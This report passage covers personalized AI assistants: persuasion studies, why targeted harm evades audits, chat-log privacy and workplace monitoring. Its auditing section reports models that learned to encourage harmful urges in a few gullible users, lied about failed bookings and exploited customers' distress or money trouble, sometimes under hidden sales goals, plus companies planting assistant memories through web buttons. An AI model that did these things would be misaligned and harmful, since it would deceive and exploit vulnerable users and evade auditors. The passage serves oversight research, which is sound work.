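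The trust argument works best where users soon find out that a recommendation was bad. If ChatGPT sent people to terrible restaurants, they would notice, and OpenAI would have good reason to stop it. But a month or two of steady trust is poor evidence that pension advice is good, because someone who bought a bad pension would still trust whoever recommended it.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has decided not to run ads in it. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore the possible causes, while one with ads would also have a reason to consider whether it could sell the user something. Anthropic adds that even ads kept separate from the answers would give the company an incentive to maximize the time people spend with the chatbot, when the most useful conversation might be a short one.

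Anthropic earns its money from subscriptions and business contracts. It acknowledges that this choice involves tradeoffs and that opt-in ads might avoid some of the problems. It also says it could revisit the policy and would explain why if it did. The company benefits from the comparison with OpenAI, but the argument about incentives seems sound, because without advertisers one fewer party wants something from Ines.

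A provider that charges for subscriptions still has a reason to sell upgrades and prevent cancellations. It gains if it offers Ines an upgrade after a bad night, and if she feels unable to cancel. Bogen, who runs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, argues that personalization appeals to companies even without ads because it ties people to a product. Language models are fairly interchangeable, so a company whose assistant has years of a user's history has an advantage over a rival with a better model.

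Renewals are also a form of approval, though a slower one than ratings or clicks. Users would drop an assistant whose advice went wrong within a few months, but not one that gave pleasant, bad advice about retirement or gradually taught them to want what it was good at providing.

Competition might help if users could easily take their history to another provider. But in *A model of behavioral manipulation*, a summary for the Brookings Institution, Acemoglu and colleagues doubt that competing platforms would necessarily manipulate people less than a single platform would. They think the effect of competition may depend on how well users recognize the possibility of manipulation. Ines can only switch to a more honest assistant if she can tell which one that is.

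## Does knowing more about a person make AI more persuasive?

The insurance example assumed that a company could tell from personal data which users were likely to accept a bad offer. Most experiments on persuasion test the narrower claim that an AI is more persuasive when it has information about the person it is arguing with. Facts such as age and political affiliation seem to add little to an argument that is already strong. Live signals from the body might add more, but the only evidence for that is a study of 24 people.

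### What the 81.2% figure compares

The best-known result comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), a study of 600 short online debates. In it, 900 people argued a randomly chosen side of questions such as whether the US should keep the penny, against either another person or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent had six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

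People who debated GPT-4 when it had these facts about them had 81.2% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than people who debated a human who didn't have them. Because both the debater and the data differ, this figure can't show how much the data contributed. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) misreads it as the advantage of a persuader with personal data over one without.

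Comparing GPT-4 with the six facts to GPT-4 without them isolates the effect of the data. The odds were 48.7% higher with the facts, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher, so the facts may have helped a lot or not at all. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* originally reported this difference as statistically significant (p = .04). An *Author Correction* published on September 3, 2026, reports p = .07 after a reanalysis and withdraws the claim that personal data had made GPT-4 much more persuasive.

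Odds can also make an effect sound larger than it is. Salvi and colleagues report that, ignoring ties, GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Converting the odds in the same way gives about 60% for GPT-4 with personal data compared with GPT-4 without it.

On average, opinions changed little. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the study by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, covered 820 of the participants. On a five-point scale, people moved 0.14 points toward GPT-4 when it had their personal data, and 0.22 points away from human opponents when neither side had personal data. More than half of the gap between these two results came from people hardening their views against human opponents, perhaps because they had just spent several minutes arguing for their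 own side.

### Tailored and generic political messages

Larger experiments have found it hard to make a good generic message more persuasive by personalizing it. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write 200-word messages on four political issues. Some messages used up to nine of the reader's real attributes, some used incorrect attributes, and the rest were generic. The table gives the average shift toward the message's position, in percentage points, compared with a control group.

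| Issue | Tailored | Generic | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Average | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

On average, tailored and generic messages did not differ significantly in persuasiveness. On China and NATO, the generic message was significantly more persuasive. On digital privacy, a message tailored to the wrong kind of person was exactly as persuasive as one tailored to the right kind. Tailoring a message to more of a person's attributes didn't reliably make it more persuasive.

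Hackenburg and Margetts suggest, as one explanation, that GPT-4 represented the views of groups such as Democrats too crudely, so its tailoring came across as stereotyped. They tested one model and one way of prompting it. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agree that the result doesn't show tailoring is ineffective and say it may be a lower bound on what AI can do.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. They tested three ways of personalizing the conversation: putting the participant's starting opinion and reasons in the prompt, training models on that information plus nine demographic and political facts, and using a second model with the same data to pick the most persuasive reply. On average, personalization increased persuasion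 by 0.43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point.

Other changes had much larger effects than personalization. The models shifted opinion by 8.3 points when given a basic instruction to be persuasive, and by 10.6 when the instruction told them to provide facts and evidence. For open-source models, choosing replies with a model trained to predict persuasion added 2.3 points without using personal data. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

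This study is large enough to rule out a big average benefit from this kind of data. But even the chatbots without personal data had some information about participants, who told them what they thought as they talked. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A conversation has room for more arguments, but some of its advantage may also come from responding to the person's own reasons. If so, a profile partly duplicates what the chatbot will learn in the first few minutes.

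### Personality and donations

Tailoring messages to personality has sometimes made them more persuasive. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) reports four studies in which political ads matched to people's personalities were more persuasive than other ads, though the effects were small. Matz, Teeny and colleagues also found that ChatGPT messages were more persuasive when matched to people's psychological profiles, including on a measure of how much people were willing to pay.

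Giving the chatbot itself a personality that matches the user's seems to do little. When Eder and colleagues had a GPT-5 chatbot act as an introvert or an extrovert, introverts rated the introverted version as less trustworthy and competent.

Two experiments in 2026 measured what people did with a small amount of real money. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, showed each participant six short posts for cancer research charities and let them donate any part of a ten-cent bonus. Some posts suited the participant's age, gender, politics and religiosity, some suited a very different person, and some were generic. GPT-4.5 wrote half the posts each participant saw, and people wrote the rest.

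In the first experiment, with 658 participants, tailored posts raised no more than generic ones, and wrongly tailored posts raised the least. In the second, with 642 participants, the average tailored post received 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for a generic post and 11.0% for a wrongly tailored one.

Both experiments used the same AI-written posts, so the second result doesn't mean that the AI had become better at tailoring. The second experiment had new participants and new human writers, who now wrote for people like themselves and competed for a $10 prize. The benefit of tailoring did not differ significantly between human and AI posts, but participants rated the AI's tailored and generic posts as equally persuasive (4.93 and 4.94 on a seven-point scale). The gain in money was also tiny, at about a quarter of a cent per post.

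Participants rated the AI's wrongly tailored posts lower, at 4.55. So if an assistant wrongly inferred from a hospital visit that Ines was religious, it might persuade her less than one that knew nothing about her.

Combining studies doesn't yet show whether personal information makes AI more persuasive, because many of the studies compare AI with humans instead of tailored messages with generic ones. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 estimates, and only one, from the GPT-4 debates, involved personal data. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) also compared AI with humans. It found that people liked personality-matched consumer ads by both about equally, which doesn't show whether the matching helped.

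### A chatbot that reads heart rate and pupil size

Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, tested whether a chatbot would be more persuasive if it received signals from the user's body during a conversation. Unlike age or politics, these signals can change from one minute to the next. In the study, 24 people wore virtual reality headsets with built-in sensors for heart rate and pupil size. Each person had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes with a chatbot running on GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against an opinion the person held on a topic such as education or the cost of living.

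In two of the conversations, the system gave the chatbot figures for how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during their latest turn, along with their resting averages. It also told the chatbot to infer the person's state, choose a suitable tone and not mention the signals. In the other two, the chatbot got neither the figures nor these instructions. The headset looked the same in all four conversations.

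Participants had one conversation with sensing and one without before the researchers told them that the chatbot could access their signals, and another of each afterwards. While the sensing was hidden, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with sensing and 2.33 without it. The difference of 1.42 points is large (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 2.17). Still, 3.75 is just below the middle of the scale, so participants didn't find the chatbot very persuasive even with sensing.

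Participants also moved toward the chatbot's position more often with sensing, in 25 of 47 conversations (53%), compared with 12 of 46 without it (26%). These counts combine conversations before and after disclosure and exclude three in which the participant started neutral. The average shift was 0.57 points larger with sensing on a seven-point scale, but the confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 1.07, so the true effect could be very small. Participants hardened their views in six conversations with sensing and six without it.

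### Was it the signal or the instructions?

This study is a good reason to run a bigger one, but it can't show that the signals themselves made the chatbot more persuasive. When Wei and colleagues turned sensing on, they also gave the chatbot new instructions, which alone could have changed how it argued. Its style did change. On average, 68% of its replies in a conversation contained a question mark with sensing, compared with 92% without it. If people were responding to a more assertive style, a company could get the same result without a headset by adding a line to the prompt.

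In a test before the main study, four researchers looked for signs that the chatbot had adapted its replies to a person's emotions. They saw such signs in 99.6% of judgments when the chatbot had both the signals and an instruction to use them, 15.1% when it had only the instruction, 2.8% when it had only the signals, and 7.1% when it had neither. So the chatbot rarely adapted visibly without both. But the researchers didn't rate whether the adaptation suited the person or persuaded anyone. A model told to infer someone's state from a set of numbers will probably give an answer whatever the numbers are.

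The study has other weaknesses. The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo, which is several generations old, recruited all the participants through university channels, and had each conversation cover a different topic. They also measured opinions immediately after each conversation, and persuasion often fades. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an average shift of 12.9 percentage points had shrunk to 1.9 when researchers contacted people again five to ten months later.

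To separate the effect of a person's signals, such as their heartbeat, from the effect of the chatbot's instructions, researchers could randomly assign the chatbot to receive either the person's own live signals or a recording from another participant. The instructions would be the same in both groups. A third group would use the plain chatbot, with neither signals nor instructions. If the chatbot were more persuasive with people's own signals than with someone else's, the information in those signals would matter. If both worked equally well and better than the plain chatbot, the instructions would explain the result.

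By a standard calculation, a study with one conversation per person would need an estimated 50 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 53% versus 26%. If the person's own signals accounted for only half of that difference, each group would need a little over 200 people.

### Does it help to tell people?

After Wei and colleagues told participants about the sensing, the gap in ratings between conversations with and without it shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, which is small enough to be due to chance. Disclosure always came halfway through the session, so tiredness or familiarity with the chatbot could have contributed. But ratings had been rising slightly and then fell abruptly by about 1.6 points at disclosure, which looks more like a reaction to the news than gradual fatigue. Telling a random half of participants at the start would show whether disclosure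 caused the drop.

Telling people that the chatbot read their pulse had no clear effect on whether their opinions changed, although a study of 24 people could easily miss an effect. People may trust a chatbot less after learning this but still find its next argument convincing. One participant who knew about the sensing said, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it."

Warnings have had mixed results in other studies. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested pop-up warnings on personality-tailored political ads in three studies, and the tailored ads kept a persuasive advantage. But *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra was less persuasive when people learned that it was trying to persuade them.

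The content of a warning may matter more than whether people get one. If Ines learns that an assistant is designed to sell her a pension, she has a reason to doubt everything it says in the pension's favor. She wouldn't know which sentence to doubt if she learned only that it reads her pulse.

### What could reconcile the results

A person's passing states may matter more to persuasion than their fixed traits. A chatbot that knows Ines's age and politics can guess which arguments suit people like her, but it can't tell whether she has just become irritated. This would explain why sensing seemed to have a large effect when demographic facts had a small one. But no experiment described here gave the same chatbot a profile of some people and live signals from others, so the difference could equally come from the instructions or the tiny sample.

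Long relationships might also matter more than single messages. Researchers have tested long-term persuasion, but they didn't vary what the chatbot knew. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruited 3,160 American voters to use a custom assistant. Participants who already used AI could bring a summary of their preferences from their old assistant, and everyone used the new one for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants' assistants quietly argued against their view of universal basic income (UBI), regular government payments to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

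Assistants that were trying to persuade people moved their opinion by 0.034 standard deviations over these eight weeks, while a single openly persuasive chat at the end of the study moved a separate group by 0.36. One problem was that UBI came up at least once for only 60% of the assistants' users, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. If the other 40% weren't affected, the effect on those it reached was about 0.057, still about a sixth of the effect of the open chat.

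Familiarity alone evidently didn't make the hidden persuasion powerful. An assistant that knew more about a user might find better opportunities to persuade, such as by raising UBI when the user was worried about losing a job, but the experiment didn't compare assistants that knew more with assistants that knew less, so we can't tell.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) varied how much a chatbot knew about its users. The study had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions, had a profile from a survey, or knew nothing in advance. How competent and useful people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on personalization. Personalization did affect how people sought advice and shared information. But the chatbot wasn't trying to persuade anyone of a particular view, and the study lasted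 only five days.

Benefits might also build up over multiple messages, which tests of single messages would miss. *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026) found that tailoring messages about physical activity to people's personalities made no difference to how they rated each message. Their overall view of the system did vary with how many tailored messages they had received, but this is only an association.

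Finally, most of the large experiments were about politics, where people often have settled opinions. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) notes that chatbots also tailor their answers to everyday questions, where users may know too little to judge whether to trust them. Ines's pension is closer to those questions than to a debate about NATO. The relationship study and the donation experiments come closer to personal choices, but neither directly compares personal choices with political ones.

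Results for opinions also do not necessarily carry over to actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) reported two experiments with 14,779 people. Conversations with AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points, but they found no correlation between the effects on attitudes and the effects on actions. A 0.43-point gain in political opinion is therefore weak evidence about how much personal data would help an assistant sell something.

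These experiments also don't test the insurance company's main source of profit, which was choosing whom to approach and when. The company used the same pitch for everyone. In the experiments, the researchers chose the people and the moment, so personal data could change only what the AI said. A harmless test of timing could ask people for a small charity donation in identical words, sometimes at random moments and sometimes at moments chosen using their sleep and heart-rate data. If the chosen moments raised more money, personal data would be valuable to an AI for timing its requests, even if tailoring the words made no difference.

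## Why is an assistant that knows its user harder to oversee?

If an assistant pressed people to buy things only when they seemed tired, a reviewer who read a handful of its conversations would probably see nothing wrong, and neither would a tester it knew nothing about. Users can't see how their data changed an answer, and reviewers have to read private records to find out. Every new channel the assistant observes also gives outsiders another way to interfere with it.

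### Harm aimed at a few users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, November 2024) showed how training can produce an assistant that treats a few people badly. Other language models played the users and gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings to replies from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. After each batch of conversations, the researchers trained Llama toward the replies with good ratings and away from those with bad ones. They repeated this until ratings stopped improving.

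In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. "Gameable" users gave a thumbs-up to replies that encouraged the urge, while the others preferred sound advice. The background information described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their urges and give everyone else sound advice. This happened even when the descriptions didn't say who was gullible.

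The model trained with 2% gameable users scored about the same on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language as it had before training, so those benchmarks did not reveal the change.

The remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data often helped. But with filtering, a travel-booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to spot. Reading the therapy model's written reasoning wouldn't have been a reliable check either, because the model almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

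No real people took part, and Williams and colleagues designed the simulated ratings to reward harm. The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce targeting, but not that any company's chatbot has learned it. Larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behavior, but even those are small and old by today's standards.

Two years later, *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found targeting in much newer models, though with a different cause. The researchers tested 15 models as customer-service assistants on 540 everyday choices. For each choice, they recorded which of two options the model recommended on its own, then told it to get the customer to choose the other. The customers' messages came in pairs that differed by one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" or "Money is not an issue for me right now."

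The researchers counted how often a model used the customer's situation as a reason to take the option it was promoting. They calculated how much more the sales goal raised that rate for vulnerable customers than for matched customers. Across the nine open-source models, the difference was 6.7 percentage points for customers in distress and 10.4 for those with money trouble. For the newest Gemini model tested, the differences were 19.4 and 21.6 points. Twelve of the 15 models used distress or money trouble against customers.

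The models didn't exploit every weakness. Customers who said they had nobody to talk to fared no worse than the matched customers, and those who said they didn't understand the subject fared slightly better. Two of OpenAI's newer models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-6.1-sol, showed no significant targeting, so developers can evidently prevent it. The customers were invented and each exchange was a single message and reply, so the experiment couldn't measure how people respond to what assistants say.

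### How many conversations to read

Suppose a share p of an assistant's conversations is harmful, and an auditor reads n of them at random. The chance of missing every harmful one is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the auditor needs:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Share of conversations affected | Conversations needed |
|---|---|
| 2% | 149 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.076% | 3,941 |

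*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's Claude during one week of December 2025. It estimated that in 0.076% of them, Claude's replies had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusional belief. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 like this.

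An auditor may not recognize a harmful conversation even when it is in the sample. If the auditor spots only half of them, the required sample rises from the 149 in the table to 299. Even when the auditor spots a bad answer, it looks like an ordinary mistake on its own. A sample of 149 would contain about three affected conversations on average, and the auditor would have to notice what those three users had in common.

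An auditor could find harm much more easily by choosing to read the assistant's conversations with vulnerable users. If half of those conversations were harmful, reading five would give a 97% chance of finding at least one harmful conversation. But to find vulnerable users, the auditor needs much the same personal information that the assistant used to single them out.

Auditors can also question an assistant themselves instead of reading other people's chats. But if a behavior depends on the user's profile, tests with a blank profile may never trigger it, no matter how many the auditor runs.

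### Tests with invented users

Testers can avoid testing with blank profiles by inventing users. Guo and colleagues gave models harmless memories of invented users and then made harmful requests. On AdvBench, a standard set of such requests, one simulated user's memories raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.4% to 5.8%. A conventional test would have measured only the 1.4% rate. Invented memories also expose the sycophancy that memory causes. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this sycophancy in 18 models and found a median failure rate of 97%.

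Whoever judges an assistant's answers needs to know about the user too. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro common questions about health and money, without giving any personal details. An AI judge then rated the safety of each answer on a seven-point scale, once for a generic user and once for a particular person whose profile it could read. For highly vulnerable people, the ratings of the same answers fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For people with few vulnerabilities, the ratings stayed at 5 or rose slightly.

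In a second experiment, the researchers added as many as five facts about the person to the question. The score for highly vulnerable people rose from 3 to almost 4, so the assistants gave somewhat safer advice when they knew more. This is a reason to share information with an assistant, even though doing so complicates testing. But an AI judge that knew the whole profile still rated the answers about a point lower than one that didn't. Kempermann and colleagues didn't check the AI judge against human experts or test chatbots' memory features, so the direction of these results is more trustworthy than their size.

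Testers can use invented users to change one fact at a time without reading anyone's private chats, but they would need to invent a lot of them. Kempermann and colleagues' profiles had 14 factors, such as income and debt. If each factor had only three possible values, there would be about 4.8 million possible profiles.

Testers therefore have to guess which facts matter. Jiang and colleagues trained software to detect when a reply exploited a customer's situation. It scored 73 on a kind of vulnerability missing from its training examples, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Software trained on the same number of examples covering every kind of vulnerability scored 84.

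### The answer the user never sees

In one of Jiang and colleagues' scenarios, an airline customer asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher, and mentions that money is very tight. Without a sales goal, the assistant recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it strongly recommended the voucher and gave the customer's tight finances as the reason. The customer sees only the second answer, which could pass for sympathetic advice.

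The effects of a personal profile are hidden in the same way. If Ines's assistant recommends a pension, she can't tell whether it would have recommended the same one to someone who had slept well. She could ask again in a mode without memory or sensing, if the provider offered one, but a single comparison wouldn't tell her much. Suppose the assistant recommends plan A 80% of the time and plan B 20% of the time, whatever it knows about her. Two answers would still disagree 32% of the time. To detect an effect of the profile, Ines would need many answers from each mode, or the provider would have to run the comparison for her.

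An outsider can learn something from a single conversation. Jiang and colleagues' best detector distinguished exploitative pressure from ordinary sales talk 83% of the time when given the customer's message and the reply. General AI models without special training were right at most 62% of the time.

It is harder to work out who is responsible. When the business told the assistant to hide its goal, detectors trained on open sales goals were close to chance at telling whether a goal lay behind the recommendation, scoring 61 for open-source models and 53 for commercial ones, where 50 is chance. Two people who judged 50 replies were right 56% and 66% of the time. Adding examples of hidden goals to the training data raised the detectors' score on the commercial models to 84, so an auditor who knows what kind of concealment to expect has a much better chance of detecting it.

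### When harm builds up slowly

Suppose Ines's assistant tells her on twelve evenings over three months that she seems too tired to call her brother. Her sleep data supports this each time, and a reviewer would approve any one of the replies on its own. By the end, she and her brother have almost stopped talking.

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, argue that safety tests neglect harm that builds up over time because there is no single bad answer to find. The cause of such harm is also hard to establish. If someone who uses an assistant is isolated, the assistant might be a cause, the person might be using it because they were already isolated, or both. Averages can hide the harm, because the same habit can help one person and harm another. Li and colleagues argue that the problem should be studied but don't present evidence that it is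 common. They also note that people reported feeling less lonely just after using AI companions.

Sharma and colleagues provide some evidence that harm can grow within a conversation. When Claude's replies had at least a moderate potential to distort a user's view of reality, the problem usually got worse as the conversation went on. Typically, the user asked for confirmation, Claude gave it, and the user built on it. But the researchers analyzed each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether the problem also grew across one person's conversations over weeks or months.

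The provider would not have spotted the problem from users' ratings, because people gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with at least moderate potential to distort their view of reality, their values or their actions. Ratings were well below average when people had acted on Claude's advice in ways that didn't reflect their values, often with signs of regret. But ratings stayed above average when people seemed to have adopted false beliefs, presumably because they hadn't noticed anything wrong.

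Memory could also help prevent slow harm. Talebirad and colleagues note that a detailed model of a user could help a student notice weeks of drift from their own goals. Ines's assistant might detect that she hasn't spoken to her brother since spring and ask whether that is what she wants. A chat-only assistant could give her the same discouraging advice without ever detecting the pattern. Whether memory helps in this way depends largely on whether anyone has designed the assistant to look for such patterns and whether the provider would profit from ignoring them.

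Researchers could measure harm that builds up slowly by following volunteers for several months, with the assistant's memory switched on for a randomly chosen half of them. The eight-week persuasion experiment with American voters shows that studies of this length are practical.

### Reading private chats

To judge the advice about Ines's brother, an auditor would have to read her private records, and the people who most need protection tend to have the most sensitive records. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one in 300 conversations. An auditor who read the 3,941 random conversations from the table would read about 13 of these.

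Software can reduce this intrusion by reading the chats and showing people only general patterns. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Anthropic built to do this. A model summarizes each conversation and leaves out private details. The system then groups similar summaries, discards groups with too few conversations or users, and has a model write a title and description for each remaining group. Another model removes any description that still contains private information. Staff see the groups, such as "debugging code" or "writing emails", without having to read the conversations.

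Clio sorted almost 20,000 invented chats into broad topics with 94% accuracy. Analyzing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Clio can also find things that a person reading individual chats would miss. For example, it helped Anthropic uncover a network of automated accounts that were producing spam for search engines.

Clio works much less well for harm to a few people, because it discards small groups to protect privacy and can discard the evidence of rare behavior along with them. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that it can't show what people do after a conversation or prove that a behavior is absent. Sharma and colleagues partly got around the first problem by having a model rate individual conversations for specific harms before grouping them. This let them measure something as rare as 0.076%, but it works only for harms someone has already defined.

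Anthropic says the system never analyzes a specific person's behavior. This is good for Ines's privacy, but it means that nobody using the system would notice the twelve evenings.

Software that summarizes private chats can still leak details from them. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio, Anthropic's chat-summarizing software, on invented medical chats and showed that its summaries could reveal private details. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. A later outside audit for Anthropic failed to identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues think it assumed too weak an attacker.

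In 2026, Anthropic also let three outside institutions (Stanford, Oxford and METR, which evaluates AI models) design their own studies with the system. Each received results based on about 250,000 conversations, according to Anthropic's account of the pilot. Anthropic left out business customers and reviewed every group by hand before sharing the results. The researchers could ask questions Anthropic might not have asked, but they still relied on the company they were studying for the data.

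### More ways in

An assistant that reads mail, web pages and files can take in text written by someone who wants to influence it. If the assistant saves that text to memory, it can affect answers for months. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were trying to plant memories in people's assistants through web page buttons that offered an AI summary. Clicking a button also instructed the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 attempts by 31 legitimate companies, in fields including health and finance.

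Microsoft counted attempts, whether or not they succeeded. It says that results varied between assistants and that some of the attempts it had seen earlier no longer worked. Users can usually delete entries they don't recognize in their memory settings. But they would first have to suspect something, and an entry naming a pension company as a trusted source might look like something they had once asked for.

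Planted memories also make it harder to work out why an assistant gave an answer. If Ines's assistant keeps recommending the same pension company, the reason could be its training, an instruction from a business, a planted memory, or the merits of the pension. An auditor might blame the assistant's provider for a bias that came from a memory planted when Ines clicked a button in March.

### Records that others can take

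Stored records also create a risk unrelated to the assistant's answers. Loomba and Leong (2026) explain in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* that saved memories usually sit in searchable storage that identifies the user, much like a customer database. Information that a model absorbed in training is much harder to look up. A thief who broke into the memory store could therefore look up Ines by name and find years of her conversations condensed into a page.

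Courts can order companies to hand over records. If Ines ended up in a legal dispute with her employer, her records might show what she had said about her manager and how badly she had slept before missing a deadline. They might also contain the assistant's guesses about her. Loomba and Leong give the example of a user who asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake, and the assistant concludes that the user is no longer allergic to gluten. Most such mistakes are harmless in a chatbot, but a wrong guess about Ines's drinking or mental health could do real damage in court. Anthropic discussed government access to data, among other issues, when it consulted civil liberties and privacy experts about Clio.

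A provider can protect users by keeping fewer records or by storing them on the user's own device, but both approaches have drawbacks. If Ines keeps the records herself, a break-in at the provider won't expose them, but someone could steal her laptop, and a court could order her to produce them. If the provider deletes records quickly, it also deletes the evidence that an auditor would need. Sharma and colleagues had this problem when they tried to study how harm had changed over a year. Anthropic keeps ordinary chats for only a limited time, so they had to use conversations that users had chosen to rate, which may not be typical.

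### Do logs make an assistant easier to audit?

Talebirad and colleagues argue that observing the user can be compatible with better oversight of the assistant. Their prototype, Organizm, keeps its information in files the user owns and stores its memories explicitly. The user can see what the assistant knows, correct it, or withdraw access.

This is a good argument for written memory over unrecorded guesses. A chat-only assistant that guesses Ines is tired may change its answer without leaving a record of why. If it had to write down "Ines is tired tonight", she could correct it, and an auditor could test its effect by asking her pension question twenty times with that line and twenty times without it to see whether the recommendation changed. For at least that one request, the test would show a comparison she normally can't see.

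For this to work, the provider would have to log exactly what the assistant received, including any sensor readings, and keep the same version of the model available. Current products fall short of that. ChatGPT users can't even see all of the newer profile it keeps of them. A log also shows what an assistant knew but not why it gave a particular answer, and the therapy chatbot's noble-sounding reasoning suggests that an assistant's own explanation shouldn't be taken at face value. Talebirad and colleagues don't test whether outsiders could audit Organizm.

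Logs are more useful for checking how an assistant treated one person than for finding out whether it treats some people worse than others. If Ines is among the 98% of users who get good advice, she could read every line of her own log and find nothing wrong. To find out what happens to the other 2%, someone would have to compare her log with many other people's, which would be just as private as hers.

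## What does workplace monitoring show about being watched?

Ines can't compare her log with other people's, but an employer can compare the records of everyone who works for it, and can change someone's pay or fire them based on what it finds. Research on workplace monitoring is therefore good evidence of what happens when the observer has power over the person observed, but weaker evidence about an assistant that people choose for themselves.

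### Why researchers know most about work

Researchers have studied electronic monitoring at work since the 1980s, and *Electronic Performance Monitoring in the Digital Workplace* reviews more than three decades of their findings. Jobs are convenient to study because many produce something to count, such as data entries or customer calls. Monitoring has also been common, and about half of the US companies in a 2007 American Management Association survey said they monitored employees electronically.

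The tools have since become much more intrusive. Knowable Magazine's *Your boss is watching you* (2026) describes employers tracking workers' location, keystrokes per minute, and the tone and pitch of their conversations with customers. Amazon continuously monitors many warehouse workers through handheld scanners, badge swipes and workstation software.

Employers often say that monitoring helps or protects workers, sometimes with good reason. A location tracker can help rescuers find a worker after an accident, but a manager can use the same tracker to see how long someone spent at lunch.

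### Average effects

*The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) provides the most detailed figures, combining 63 studies covering 70 separate samples. In some studies, researchers monitored some people and not others. Many other studies compared groups already working with and without monitoring, or asked employees how closely their employer monitored them. The table shows how strongly monitoring correlated with each outcome, from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship.

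| Outcome | Samples | Correlation with monitoring | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | 16 | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 34 | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Performance | 32 | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Rule-breaking and similar behavior | 11 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

These effects are small. If a company monitored half of its staff, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that about 54% of the monitored workers were more stressed than the company's median worker, compared with 46% of the others. But Siegel and colleagues found no improvement in performance, the benefit that employers most often hope for. This surprised them, because an earlier meta-analysis had found one.

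The average covers real differences between workplaces. The spread of results suggests that the correlation between monitoring and performance would fall between about −0.2 and 0.2 in most settings. In one study in the review, airline captains saved fuel when they were monitored, especially if they had a target to meet. *The Invisible Eye* found that call-center workers did better on measures of call quality when they were assessed more often, but it did not compare them with unmonitored workers.

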